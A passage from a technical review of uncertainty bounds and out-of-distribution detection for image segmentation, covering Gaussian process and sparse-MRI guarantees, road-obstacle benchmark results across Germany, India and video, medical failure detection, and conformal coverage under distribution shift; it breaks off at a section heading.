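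The real difficulty is the standard deviation, which becomes small only near training data. In *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2021) bound the variance at $x$ using only the number $n_\rho$ of training points within a distance $\rho$. For a kernel that depends only on distance and decreases with it,

$$\sigma_N^2(x) \le k(0) - \frac{k(\rho)^2}{k(0) + \sigma_n^2/n_\rho}\,.$$

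With a length scale of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, ten points within 0.1 of an input bring the standard deviation there down to 0.105 or less. If the data are spread evenly over a unit square, about 320 points are needed to put an average of ten that close to the centre. In a ten-dimensional unit cube, about 39 billion are needed. Longer length scales would let more distant points contribute, but they assume a smoother function.

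Information gain, which *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (2020) describes as a measure of how difficult the problem is, grows in a similar way. It eventually grows more slowly than the number of observations, because later observations partly repeat earlier ones. In high dimensions, this slowdown may begin only after a very large number of observations. With a squared exponential kernel and a length scale of 0.2, the covariance between neighbouring corners of a unit cube is 0.000004, so an observation at one corner reveals almost nothing about the function at another. A cube in 100 dimensions has about $10^{30}$ corners, and the information gain can grow in proportion to the number of observations until every corner has been observed. Even then, the standard deviation at the centre of the cube would be practically 1, the same as with no data.

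Such data can even make a guarantee worse. With ten thousand observations at different corners, the multiplier is 10.3, as calculated above. The standard deviation at the centre is 1, so the error bound there is also 10.3. But a function with a norm of at most 2 cannot exceed 2 anywhere, and the prediction at the centre is almost zero, so the error is at most about 2. Another bound from Fiedler and colleagues, which assumes that noise and inputs are independent, gives about 2 here. Neither bound adds anything to what the assumptions already imply about the function at the centre.

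The error of a neural network divides into the same easy and hard parts. *Pointwise confidence estimation in the non-linear ℓ²-regularized least squares* (Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori, 2025) splits the error at an input into variance, which is how much the prediction depends on noise in the training labels, and bias, which is the error that remains in the average prediction. The paper derives a bound on the variance for networks, which widens when the input is unlike the training data in the features the network has learned. Making the bound hold at every point of a sphere adds a factor of about $\sqrt d$, much like the multiplier in the grid argument.

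They do not bound the bias. Bounding it normally requires smoothness assumptions, and they note that the resulting bounds are often pessimistic and suffer from the curse of dimensionality. Bias may be the larger problem for unknown objects, for example when every member of an ensemble labels a crate "road".

Lederer and colleagues remark in their 2021 paper that the standard deviation at $x$ also goes to zero if the data are dense along a line or other low-dimensional surface through $x$, so the data don't have to fill the entire space. Street scenes occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, because neighbouring pixels are related and roads, cars and buildings follow regular patterns. If that part has few dimensions and the new image lies in it, a manageable amount of data could be enough. An image with a new kind of object may lie outside it, where the standard deviation should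 be large. This would help detect that the image is unusual, but it wouldn't give a small bound on the error.

### Images that depend on only a few quantities

Dean and Recht apply this idea to camera images. They consider a vehicle whose camera image depends only on a few known quantities, such as its position. During training, a simple but noisy sensor also measures the position. The task is to learn to estimate position from the image alone.

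Their estimator compares a new image with every training image and averages the positions recorded for those that look similar, giving more weight to closer matches. For any given image $z$ with at least one match, the error is at most

$$\gamma L_h + \frac{\sigma_\eta}{\sqrt{s(z)}}\sqrt{\log\left(\frac{p^2\sqrt{s(z)}}{\delta}\right)}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $\gamma$ is the distance within which two images count as similar, $L_h$ limits how fast position can change with the image, $\sigma_\eta$ is the sensor noise, $p$ is the number of quantities and $s(z)$ is the total weight of the matches. A smaller $\gamma$ reduces the error from averaging over different positions but leaves fewer matches to average out the noise. All of these values are easy to compute from the training data except $L_h$.

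The bound extends to every image in a region only if the training data cover the region densely. Dean and Recht's procedure therefore drives the vehicle to positions sampled uniformly from the region. The bound on the performance lost by controlling the vehicle with the learned estimator then shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/(p+4)}$, where $T$ is the number of training images. Halving this bound takes about 64 times as many images for $p=2$, 16,000 times for $p=10$ and $2\times10^{31}$ times for $p=100$.

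The exponent depends on the number of quantities, not the number of pixels. Dean and Recht simulated a drone whose colour images, at 300 by 400 pixels, had 360,000 values each but depended only on the drone's two position coordinates. A guarantee at every input is therefore possible for large images, provided they vary in only a few ways. This is the best counterexample to the claim that high-dimensional inputs rule out such guarantees.

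The experiments also showed how quickly the method fails where the data are not dense. Dean and Recht collected 2,000 training images along circles with radii between 35 and 45 metres. The drone then successfully followed an ellipse with radii of 38 and 40 metres. On an ellipse with radii of 32 and 40 metres, which leaves the sampled region, the errors grew until the drone became unstable and did not recover.

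In a driving simulation, the images depended on the direction the car faced as well as its position. The car failed on a path through well-sampled positions because the training images did not include enough directions. It completed the same path when it used a standard mapping method, which adds new images to its map during the drive.

The theory assumes that each position corresponds to exactly one image and vice versa, and that this mapping is continuous in both directions. This is plausible for an empty, unchanging scene with a distinctive appearance. On a real road, the image also depends on other vehicles, pedestrians, weather and the position of the sun, and each of these adds quantities that the training data must cover. A crate, for example, adds its position, size, shape and colour. If the model does not include crates, the guarantee does not apply to an image that contains one,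 however much data is collected from empty scenes.

### Networks that preserve distance

Kernel-based bounds need a useful measure of distance between inputs, and raw pixel values provide a poor one. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, adding a crate of 50 by 50 pixels to a Cityscapes frame, and so changing each colour value in that area by 0.5, produces a frame at a Euclidean distance of 43 from the original. Brightening the entire frame by 0.02, which a person would barely notice, produces one at a distance of 50.

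SNGP and DUE, two methods for image classifiers, therefore measure distance in a network's features and place a Gaussian process on top of them. Ordinary training can give very different inputs nearly the same features, as Li and colleagues showed with cats and dogs. The two methods try to prevent this by limiting how much each layer can stretch or compress distances. They use residual blocks, which add a correction $g(x)$ to their input $x$. If $g$ never stretches a distance by more than a factor $c<1$, then

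$$(1-c)\lVert x-x'\rVert \le \lVert (x+g(x))-(x'+g(x'))\rVert \le (1+c)\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

The lower limit prevents two different inputs from having the same features. Developers enforce the condition with spectral normalisation, which rescales the weights of each layer.

The limits weaken quickly with depth. With $c = 0.5$ and ten blocks, distances can shrink to a thousandth of their original size or grow 58-fold. In segmentation, the features of one pixel are typically a few hundred numbers computed from a large image patch, which has more dimensions than the features do. Any continuous function from a higher-dimensional space to a lower-dimensional one maps some different inputs to the same point, so the lower limit cannot hold for all patches.

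*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) extends SNGP to segmentation with a Gaussian process that maps each pixel's features to class scores. The researchers tested it and two related methods on simulated driving scenes whose conditions they could change gradually. They measured calibration, or how well a pixel's uncertainty matched its chance of being wrong. In one of the paper's comparisons, ensembles and MC dropout were better calibrated than most methods of this type, and SNGP was the only one of these methods that consistently beat softmax entropy. This moderately supports SNGP, but calibration under changing conditions is a different task from finding an unknown object.

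These methods replace dense data with the assumption that distance in feature space reflects the differences that matter. Developers can compute a limit on how much each layer stretches distances, but they can only find out whether a crate will be far from asphalt in feature space by testing examples. SNGP and DUE also produce a standard deviation without the proven bound on the error that the Gaussian process guarantees provide.

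### Certified confidence near stand-in outliers

GOOD and ProoD, two other methods for image classifiers, limit a network's confidence instead of its error. Both train the network on stand-in outliers, then provide a proof that its confidence stays low on each outlier and on every image that differs from it by at most a small amount $\epsilon$ in each pixel value.

The proof tracks a range of possible values through the network. If two inputs lie in $0.5 \pm 0.01$ and $0.3 \pm 0.01$, a unit that computes twice the first minus the second must lie in $0.7 \pm 0.03$. Repeating this for every unit gives an upper limit on the final confidence. The ranges usually widen from layer to layer, so a network needs special training to keep the limit low enough to be useful.

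ProoD applies this proof only to a separate network that estimates the probability $p_{\text{in}}$ that an image is familiar. It then spreads the remaining probability evenly over the $K$ classes, so the confidence can be at most

$$p_{\text{in}} + \frac{1-p_{\text{in}}}{K}\,.$$

If there are 19 classes and $p_{\text{in}}$ is proven to be at most 10%, the confidence cannot exceed 14.7% anywhere in the neighbourhood. The limit holds whatever the main classifier predicts, so that classifier can keep its ordinary architecture.

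A developer can check such a certificate for any image by computation alone, with no assumption about where the image came from. The certificates replace dense data with the assumption that a future unknown will lie within $\epsilon$ of a certified image, which nobody can check in advance. For $\epsilon = 0.01$, covering all possible small photographs of 3,072 values would take $50^{3072}$ neighbourhoods, a number with more than 5,000 digits. A new photograph of a crate will almost certainly differ from every stand-in outlier by more than 0.01 in some pixel. The certificates therefore defend well against someone who makes tiny changes to a known outlier to fool the detector, but recognising a new kind of object still depends on ordinary generalisation.

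### Confidence intervals under sparsity

Medical imaging provides an example where the amount of data needed grows very slowly with dimension. A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner doesn't record pixels directly. It measures combinations of them, and taking fewer measurements makes the scan faster. The usual model is

$$b = Ax^* + \varepsilon,$$

where $x^*$ is the unknown image, $b$ contains the measurements, $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise and the matrix $A$, which is known, describes how the scanner combines pixels. There are fewer measurements than unknown values, so many images fit the data. The solution becomes well determined if $x^*$ is sparse, meaning that most of its values are zero, possibly after a change of representation.

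The LASSO, a standard method for such problems, looks for an image that fits the measurements while penalising the sum of its absolute values. This pulls values towards zero. In the simplest case, a value measured as 5.0 might become 4.7. The debiased LASSO corrects this by adding back part of what the estimate $\hat x$ fails to explain:

$$\hat x^u = \hat x + \frac{1}{n} M A^\top (b - A\hat x)$$

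Here $n$ is the number of measurements and $M$ approximately inverts $A^\top A/n$. The remaining error is a Gaussian part plus a remainder. When the remainder is negligible, the usual formula for Gaussian errors gives a confidence interval for each value.

*High-Dimensional Confidence Regions in Sparse MRI* (2024) proves that, up to a constant factor, it is enough to have

$$n \ge \max\{s\log^2 s\,\log p,\ s\log^2 p\}$$

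measurements, where $p$ is the number of unknown values and $s$ is the number that are not zero. With $s = 100$, increasing $p$ from a thousand to a million only doubles this expression. The intervals become narrower in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, with no dimension in the exponent. *With or Without Replacement?* (2024) shows intervals of this kind for individual pixels along a line through an image.

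In *Uncertainty Quantification for Learned ISTA*, Hoppe, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2023) extend the method to a neural network by applying the same correction to the network's output. ISTA solves the LASSO problem in repeated steps. Learned ISTA turns each step into a layer and trains the weights, so it needs far fewer steps. In simulations, the researchers recovered signals with 1,000 values, about 100 of them non-zero, from 600 or 800 measurements with noise of about 10%. After 16 layers, the errors of the corrected estimates closely followed the predicted Gaussian distribution.

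The guarantee covers each value separately. With 95% intervals for 1,000 values, about 50 would miss the true value on average. The guarantee is also asymptotic, meaning coverage approaches 95% as the number of measurements grows. The neural network's remainder is small only if the network already reconstructs the image well. Hoppe and colleagues cite a theorem that suitable weights exist, but they acknowledge that training may not find them.

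Here the guarantee relies on sparsity and the known matrix $A$ instead of dense data. The scanner's design determines $A$, so engineers can verify it, and they can test sparsity on complete scans of similar patients. With the LASSO, a sparse image doesn't need to resemble any earlier one, so an unusual tumour need not break the guarantee. This is an advantage over methods that depend on the training data covering every case.

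The result does not transfer directly to segmentation. No known matrix connects the class of a pixel to the colours that a camera records, so the segmentation network has to learn this connection. In a hospital, the intervals could show how far to trust the pixel values that enter the network, but they would not bound the network's errors in labelling those pixels.

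## Whether detectors keep working on new roads, objects and scanners

No guarantee described so far covers a kind of object that nobody anticipated. For such objects, the evidence that a detector works comes from benchmarks, and some of the results are now very good. RbA, trained on stand-in outliers, has an AUPRC of 95.12% on the obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan. Researchers who favour better features and more data see such results as evidence that networks can detect unknown objects in general. Sceptics reply that a test set contains a few dozen objects on a handful of roads. Results from other roads, other cameras and hospitals help to show which side is right.

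### What the road benchmarks contain

The 2016 dataset LostAndFound shows obstacles that researchers placed on German streets and filmed with the same setup as Cityscapes. Its labels mark only the obstacles and the road surface. Chan and colleagues found labelling mistakes in it and objected that it treats children and bicycles as obstacles, although both appear in the Cityscapes training images. They removed the affected images and named the remaining set of 1,043 images LostAndFound-NoKnown.

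*Fishyscapes* (Blum et al., 2019) includes one test set made by pasting objects into Cityscapes images and another made by adding labels to LostAndFound. The added labels mark known regions beyond the road, so false alarms on buildings and parked cars also count. The LostAndFound set has 100 public validation images and 275 hidden test images.

SegmentMeIfYouCan differs more from Cityscapes. Its anomaly track has web photographs from around the world, in which animals and unusual vehicles fill between 0.5% and 40% of the image. Its obstacle track combines 222 new photographs with 105 from an earlier dataset. The photographs show stuffed toys, sleighs, tree stumps and other objects on Swiss and German roads, some at night or in snow. The labels for both tracks are hidden, so developers have to submit their predictions.

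| Test set | Images | Scenes | Kinds of object | AUPRC of random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LostAndFound-NoKnown | 1,043 | 12 | 7 | 0.8% |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found, validation | 100 | 12 | 7 | 0.3% |
| Anomaly track | 100 | 100 | 26 | 14.4% |
| Obstacle track | 327 | 8 | 31 | 0.3% |

The last column is the share of unknown pixels among those that the benchmark scores, which is roughly the AUPRC that random guessing would get. The road detector by Varghese and colleagues had an AUPRC of 14.6% on the anomaly track, which is no better than guessing.

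The number of images overstates how much a test set can show about new objects, because many images show the same object from different distances. Even if the 31 obstacles were a random sample of everything that might lie on a road, a detector that found them all could still miss up to 9% of kinds of obstacle, at 95% confidence. With the seven kinds in LostAndFound, it could miss up to 35%. The real samples are also not random. Shoeb and colleagues note that safety rules for recording keep the scenes simple, with few partly hidden or moving obstacles.

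### The same detectors on two test sets

Shoeb and colleagues compiled results on the obstacle track and on LostAndFound-NoKnown. The table shows ten of the 16 methods that appear in both lists.

| Detector | Stand-in outliers | Obstacle track AUPRC | Obstacle track FPR95 | LostAndFound AUPRC | LostAndFound FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | Yes | 95.12% | 0.08% | 79.25% | 22.57% |
| UEM | Yes | 94.38% | 0.10% | 81.04% | 1.45% |
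| Segment-level likelihood ratio | Yes | 92.00% | 0.20% | 83.70% | 100.00% |
| PixOOD | No | 88.90% | 0.30% | 85.07% | 4.46% |
| DaCUP | No | 81.50% | 1.13% | 81.37% | 7.36% |
| JSRNet | No | 28.09% | 28.86% | 74.17% | 6.59% |
| Maximum softmax probability | No | 15.72% | 16.60% | 30.14% | 33.20% |
| MC dropout | No | 4.88% | 50.31% | 36.78% | 35.55% |
| Ensemble | No | 1.06% | 77.20% | 2.89% | 82.03% |
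| Normalizing flow on features | No | 0.82% | 46.38% | 61.70% | 10.36% |

The same nine methods have the highest AUPRC on both test sets, and the rank correlation across all 16 methods is 0.80. Among those nine, however, it is only 0.15. Results on the two benchmarks are therefore consistent about which methods work at all but hardly consistent about which good method is best, so a new detector that gains two points on one may well lose two on the other.

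To catch 95% of the obstacle pixels in LostAndFound, RbA has to flag 22.57% of the road, or about 72,000 pixels in an average frame. This is the most surprising result, because LostAndFound has the same camera setup, country and lighting as Cityscapes, so one would expect RbA to do better there than on snowy roads. The false alarms are probably so frequent because RbA gives some obstacles scores as low as those of ordinary road. The segment-level method's false-alarm rate of 100% probably has a similar cause. The method scores only regions that SAM outlines, and if SAM overlooks more than 5% of the obstacle pixels, no threshold short of flagging everything can catch 95%.

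Unfamiliar roads explain the results of JSRNet and the normalizing flow. Both learn what Cityscapes looks like, and LostAndFound looks the same. The obstacle track has different road surfaces, which Chan and colleagues blame for the poor results of methods based on Cityscapes statistics. DaCUP, JSRNet's successor, scores about 81% on both sets, so this particular weakness can be fixed.

Training on stand-in outliers doesn't guarantee good results on new roads. PEBAL, which uses them, scored only 4.98% on the obstacle track. ATTA, also trained with outliers, first checks whether the whole image comes from an unfamiliar domain and, if so, adapts the network before looking for unknown objects. It reached 76.26%, but the adaptation nearly doubles the computing time. The version of RbA that reached 95.12% uses a backbone with about 200 million parameters, which Shoeb and colleagues consider impractical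 for real-time use in cars.

### What changes when the network stays the same

Published detectors differ in backbone, score and training data, so comparisons between them mix the effects of all three. Shoeb and colleagues separated some of these effects by testing three simple methods on the same architecture, a DINOv2 encoder and a decoder, which together reach 83% mIoU on Cityscapes.

| Method | Obstacle track AUPRC | Obstacle track FPR95 | LostAndFound AUPRC | LostAndFound FPR95 |
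|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 42.73% | 4.26% | 60.19% | 12.88% |
| Softmax entropy | 42.73% | 4.27% | 36.87% | 14.86% |
| Entropy maximization with COCO outliers | 81.51% | 0.99% | 85.42% | 1.15% |

The architecture is the same in every row, so the difference between the two entropy rows comes from outlier training. It roughly doubled AUPRC on both test sets and lowered mIoU by about 2 points. With outlier training, entropy, an old and simple method, had a higher AUPRC and a lower FPR95 on LostAndFound than any of the 16 methods in the larger comparison.

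On LostAndFound, the maximum logit score was 23 points better than entropy. The two have exactly the same AUPRC on the obstacle track, which could be a copying error, since their component-level F1 scores there differ, at 21.89% and 15.04%.

These results complicate the finding from RbA's backbone experiments that better features help more than outliers. DINOv2 is a very strong feature extractor, but simple scores computed from its features still missed a great deal. PixOOD also uses DINOv2 without outliers, yet it reached 88.90% on the obstacle track. The features evidently contain information about unknown objects that is missing from the logits. Developers can recover that information by training on outliers or by modelling the features directly.

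### What the scoring leaves out

The obstacle track has little room left for measured improvement. Wizwand, a site that collects published results, listed a best AUPRC of 95.29% in June 2026, barely above RbA's figure in the 2025 review. The site's list is incomplete, since its best anomaly-track result, 93.75%, is below a 94.5% result published in 2025. Shoeb and colleagues describe the existing benchmarks as saturated. Scores near the maximum are less reassuring because the benchmarks do not count every error that matters for driving.

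**The benchmarks score only the road.** On the obstacle track and LostAndFound, everything outside the road is excluded from scoring, so a detector can flag every house and tree without penalty. In LostAndFound the scored area is about 15% of the image. Annotators outline the road for the benchmarks, but in a car a second network normally has to do this, and the benchmarks don't count that network's mistakes. If it labels a crate as "not road", the obstacle detector won't be applied to the crate, however accurate the detector is.

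Before computing component-level scores, the default method deletes predicted regions smaller than 50 pixels on the obstacle track and 500 on the anomaly track. Chan and colleagues based these limits on the sizes of the smallest labelled objects. Shoeb and colleagues object that the filter discards small detections, which are one of the main advantages of segmentation, and does not penalize scattered false alarms. A detector could wrongly flag 1% of a Cityscapes-sized frame in about 430 specks of 49 pixels each, and none of them would count toward the component-level score.

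**Setting the threshold with test labels can make a fragile detector look robust.** Suppose a detector gives every familiar pixel a score of 0.990 and every unknown pixel a score of 0.992. Its AUPRC is 100%, but a developer who sets the threshold at 0.993 will detect nothing. Shoeb and colleagues report that some detectors have a narrow range of useful scores, which the standard measures don't show.

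Even with a threshold chosen this way, a detector with good pixel scores can miss many objects. When the benchmark appeared, entropy maximization led the obstacle track with an AUPRC of 85.1% and an FPR95 of 0.8%. In Chan and colleagues' tests, it missed 136 of the 388 obstacles at the most lenient overlap cut-off and raised 151 false alarms.

*OoDIS* (Nekrasov, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) added labels for individual objects to SegmentMeIfYouCan and Fishyscapes. It measures average precision (AP), for which a detector must outline each object separately and rank its outlines by confidence. The measure averages over ten overlap cut-offs from 50% to 95% and includes objects as small as 10 pixels. UGainS, which uses RbA's scores to prompt SAM, had the highest AP on the obstacle track (27.2%). Mask2Anomaly's AP was 17.2%, although its pixel-level AUPRC on that track is 93.22%.

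Part of this gap comes from the stricter task, which counts merging two touching boxes as an error even though a car should avoid both anyway. The images are also harder. OoDIS has 412 for this track, which matches the usual 327 plus 85 taken at night or in extreme weather that the main benchmark leaves out. But UGainS reached only 46.5% even at the 50% cut-off alone.

### From German roads to Indian ones

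Laskar and colleagues (2025), in *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns*, tested directly what happens when the roads change. Their dataset, ISSU, comes from recordings of Indian traffic. Annotators searched existing images for objects within two metres of the road that could damage a vehicle or force it to change course. The dataset has three parts:

- 3,436 training images without any of these objects.
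- 980 still images that contain them, for testing.
- 1,138 labelled frames from 103 video clips, also for testing and recorded with a different camera.

The test images have labels for both known classes and unknown objects. The researchers could therefore train each detector on Cityscapes or on the Indian training images, test it on the same unknown objects, and check how well it segmented everything else.

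The table shows detectors trained on Cityscapes and tested on the still images. The road columns include only road pixels and unknown objects.

| Detector | Whole image AUPRC | Whole image FPR95 | Road only AUPRC | Road only FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixOOD | 11.44% | 73.73% | 92.30% | 5.10% |
| DaCUP | 5.16% | 50.69% | 85.95% | 9.23% |
| RbA with outliers | 56.39% | 80.75% | 76.14% | 68.89% |
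| UNO | 55.54% | 92.96% | 66.25% | 90.81% |

PixOOD transferred very well from Germany to India when it was scored only on the road, but it was almost useless when scored over the whole image. Limiting the scoring to the road removes easy background, so unknown pixels make up more of the total and AUPRC automatically rises somewhat. That cannot explain why FPR95 was 74% over the whole image and only 5% on the road.

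The component-level F1 scores show how much of the problem comes from the change of country.

| Detector | Whole image, trained on Cityscapes | Whole image, trained in India | Road only, trained on Cityscapes | Road only, trained in India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixOOD | 1.8% | 1.9% | 28.0% | 27.9% |
| RbA without outliers | 11.2% | 15.3% | 25.6% | 29.5% |
| RbA with outliers | 9.6% | 20.2% | 17.5% | 37.0% |
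| UNO | 27.8% | 27.7% | 38.5% | 41.5% |

Training on Indian images made no difference to PixOOD, so the move from Germany did not cause its false alarms off the road. It appears to have trouble with complex backgrounds anywhere. RbA trained with stand-in outliers, by contrast, lost about half its score when it had not been trained on Indian streets. The outliers raised RbA's F1 when the training images were local and lowered it when they were not, but they improved AUPRC in both cases. Developers who choose between methods using German test images would not discover this.

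Local training data considerably reduced false alarms for the best methods. Over whole still images, the lowest FPR95 of any detector was 50.69% with Cityscapes training and 3.0% with Indian training. Part of this gain disappeared on video frames from a new camera, where the lowest FPR95 with Indian training was 24.7% and the best AUPRC fell from 79.2% to 45.2%. The clips may also contain harder scenes, so the camera may not explain the whole drop.

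The worst failures involve objects that a detector misses entirely. When trained on Cityscapes, RbA and UNO caught about 80% of unknown pixels at a false-positive rate of 15% or less. Lowering the threshold further added only false alarms until most of the image was flagged. Laskar and colleagues looked at the images and found whole unknown objects with scores as low as those of familiar ones. This supports the same explanation for RbA's false alarms on LostAndFound. Setting UNO's threshold to catch 95% of unknown pixels reduced its segmentation accuracy from 68.1% to 12.0% when wrongly flagged pixels counted as errors.

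Object size also mattered. On the still images, PixOOD had an F1 of 22.4% for the smallest objects and 20.3% for the largest, while RbA with outliers scored 11.9% and 69.9%. A method that labels small patches separately can find a stone but breaks up a large vehicle, while one that proposes whole regions can keep the vehicle intact but misses the stone. Laskar and colleagues conclude that detectors need to improve on new domains and on both small and large objects.

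### Obstacles in video

An obstacle appears in many video frames as a vehicle approaches it, and a detector could use those frames together. Rai, Karthik and colleagues (2025) assembled four sets of videos to test this in *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation*. SOS and LostAndFound come from Germany, and LidarSOD comes from India. The fourth set, AsRO, which the researchers compiled from Chinese recordings, has 12,480 frames in 12 long sequences, with traffic cones, poles, dustbins and tricycles as obstacles.

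They adapted 11 existing methods and added two new ones. The better of the two new methods, CC-SAM2, keeps SAM 2 fixed, trains a new decoder for the known classes, and uses the maximum logit as its score. The table gives AUPRC.

| Videos | Random guessing | Maximum logit | RbA | CC-SAM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOS | 0.89% | 74.44% | 86.19% | 79.24% |
| LostAndFound | 0.73% | 10.39% | 43.01% | 57.83% |
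| LidarSOD | 0.39% | 1.80% | 2.05% | 14.00% |

RbA's AUPRC ranges from 2% to 86% across three sets of road obstacles. The researchers attribute the results on LidarSOD to differences between Indian and German roads and to poor light at night. According to Chan and colleagues, LidarSOD is also difficult because its makers wanted to evaluate several sensors together, including lidar, and chose conditions in which a camera struggles. PixOOD's success on Indian roads in ISSU suggests that the country alone does not explain the poor results on LidarSOD.

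RbA's 43% on LostAndFound is also far below the 79% in the review, although both sets of frames come from the same recordings. The video researchers retrained or adapted the methods and selected different frames, so a published score depends on the implementation as well as on the roads.

CC-SAM2 had the lowest FPR95 on all four sets. On AsRO, its FPR95 was 3.90%, but its AUPRC was only 2.13% because obstacles make up 0.02% of the pixels. At the threshold that detects 95% of obstacle pixels, about one flagged pixel in 200 belongs to an obstacle. CC-SAM2 was also weaker at finding separate objects, with a component-level F1 of 14.7% on LostAndFound, compared with 44.3% for the maximum logit on single images.

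These gains probably do not come from using several frames. When the researchers gave CC-SAM2 four frames at a time instead of two, its AUPRC on SOS fell from 65.3% to 42.6%, and to 16.9% with eight. They suspect that the labelled frames, at three per second, are too far apart. On their consistency measure, which counts only pixels that a detector labels correctly in every frame of a sequence, CC-SAM2 scored 43.3% on SOS. The maximum logit scored 60.2%, although it processes each frame separately. SAM 2's broad pretraining is a more plausible reason for the low false-positive rates.

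These video sets also leave out the hardest obstacles, because the researchers removed any smaller than 100 pixels from LidarSOD and any smaller than 225 pixels from SOS and LostAndFound. A 225-pixel obstacle covers the same area as a square 15 pixels wide, and a car approaching at speed needs to detect it before it appears much larger.

### Unfamiliar scans and failed segmentations

In medicine, the usual concern is that a network will outline a familiar organ badly because the scan is unusual. A detector can give the whole scan one score and flag it for a clinician to check. Feature distances are a natural choice for this score, but three-dimensional scans produce very large feature vectors. *Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Woodland et al., 2024) puts these vectors at about ten times the size of a classifier's.

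This causes a problem for the Mahalanobis distance, which requires the inverse of a covariance matrix. With 10,000 features, the matrix has about 50 million distinct entries. If there are only 500 training scans, the data vary in at most 499 directions, so the inverse does not exist. Reducing each scan to 20 numbers leaves 210 entries, few enough to estimate reasonably well from 500 scans.

Average pooling, a common way to shrink the features, replaces each feature's values at all positions in the scan with their mean, which can hide a local abnormality. If a feature changes by 3 at one of 64 positions, its mean changes by less than 0.05. *Dimensionality Reduction for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Image Segmentation* (Woodland et al., 2023) instead uses principal component analysis to shrink the features of Swin UNETR, a transformer-based segmentation network, before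 computing the distance.

Their 2024 study extended the test to four networks that segment the liver, including some for computed tomography and one based on nnU-Net, a widely used segmentation system. The reduced features worked better than average pooling on all four. They also proposed replacing the Mahalanobis distance with the distance to the $k$-th nearest training scan.

Testing four networks makes it less likely that the result depends on one architecture, but all four segment the same organ. Reducing dimension also requires an assumption about what future scans will look like. If the components are computed from the training scans alone, the reduction discards directions in which those scans barely vary, and images from a new scanner might differ in one of those directions. Li and colleagues encountered a similar problem with photographs.

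Unfamiliar scans may not be the right thing to look for, since a network may segment a liver perfectly on a scanner it has never seen and may fail on a small tumour in a scan that looks ordinary. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (Zenk et al., 2024) therefore evaluates methods by how well they identify bad segmentations, whatever the cause.

They measured quality with the Dice score, which is twice the overlap of the predicted and true regions divided by the sum of their sizes. A scan's risk is one minus its Dice score. To evaluate a confidence score, they accepted the most confident scans first and plotted the average risk as they accepted more. The area under this curve, called AURC, is lower when the bad segmentations come last.

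Suppose four scans have Dice scores of 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.30, and risk is one minus Dice. If the confidence score ranks them in that order, from most to least confident, the average risk is 0.10 after one scan, 0.125 after two, 0.15 after three and 0.29 after all four, for a mean of 0.17. If the same segmentations are ranked with the 0.30 scan first and the others in their original order, the mean is 0.43.

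The best method was an ensemble that scored each scan by the average Dice score between pairs of its members' outlines. The simplest baseline averaged a single network's entropy over the scan. On kidney tumours and on a Covid dataset, the two methods differed by more than 0.1 in area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). Zenk and colleagues interpret a difference of 0.1 as an increase of 0.1 in the mean Dice score when a hospital rejects low-confidence scans, averaged over all possible confidence thresholds.

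Averaging entropy over a whole scan works badly for small structures. If two networks each mark 100 voxels as tumour with no overlap, they disagree on 200 voxels. In a scan of 10 million voxels, this hardly changes the average entropy, even though the pairwise Dice score is zero.

Ensembles were close to useless for finding obstacles on roads. The way the scores combine the members' predictions may explain part of this, but finding obstacles also differs from outlining organs. Networks tend to disagree about the edge of a liver that is hard to outline, but they may all give a crate the same wrong label. Zenk and colleagues conclude that detecting failures and detecting out-of-distribution scans may require different methods. A hospital that installs a new scanner might need both, since detecting that the scanner is unfamiliar does not identify which liver outlines the clinician should redraw.

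## Whether a calibration guarantee survives a change in the data

A hospital that installs a new scanner loses any conformal guarantee on its segmentation network, because the new scans are not exchangeable with the calibration scans. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, calls the conformal guarantee "distribution-free but not distribution-shift-free", meaning that it holds for any distribution as long as the calibration and test images both come from it. Viti, Karabelas and Holler (2025) acknowledge that *CONSIGN*, their conformal method for segmentation, does not address shifted or out-of-distribution data.

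Several statistical methods can recover part of the guarantee. They all require some knowledge of how the data have changed, and none covers kinds of objects that are missing from the calibration data.

### Coverage measured in new hospitals and in fog

In *Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation*, Adhikary, Chabi and Mastmeyer (2026) measured how a guarantee fails when scans come from a different group of patients. They trained nnU-Net on AMOS, a public collection of CT scans. For each of 12 organs, they chose a probability cut-off meant to keep the average share of missed voxels at or below 10%. They then tested the network with the same cut-offs on 163 cases from RAOS, a clinical collection that includes many patients who have had organs removed.

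| Organ | Missed voxels, AMOS calibration cases | Missed voxels, RAOS |
|---|---|---|
| Liver | 6.3% | 8.5% |
| Bladder | 6.1% | 8.8% |
| Spleen | 6.4% | 10.5% |
| Right kidney | 6.4% | 14.3% |
| Pancreas | 6.3% | 15.2% |
| Gallbladder | 6.3% | 16.1% |
| Duodenum | 6.3% | 29.7% |

When AMOS itself was split into calibration and test cases, each organ met the target in at least 95% of splits. On RAOS, seven of the 12 organs missed it. Two of the other five, the adrenal glands, met it only because their cut-off was zero, which marks every voxel in the scan as adrenal gland.

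A guarantee can also appear to survive a change in the data because the calibration set is small. With only 59 calibration cases, the number of organs over the limit typically fell from seven to two, although the network was no better suited to RAOS than before. A smaller calibration set needs a larger safety margin, so the cut-offs were lower and the masks larger.

Surgery does not seem to explain the failures, since the average share of missed voxels was 11.1% in patients without excised organs and 12.2% in those with full excisions. The data do not include scanner or protocol details, so the cause remains unknown.

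*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports a similar failure on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals. Coverage met its target on images from the original source but not on shifted ones. The guarantee also failed when class frequencies changed. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) reports that average coverage for image classifiers under fog ranged from about 40% to 97%, depending on the method and test setting. Searches of recent papers found no comparable measurement for a segmentation network under changed weather or with a new road camera.

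### Reweighting the calibration images

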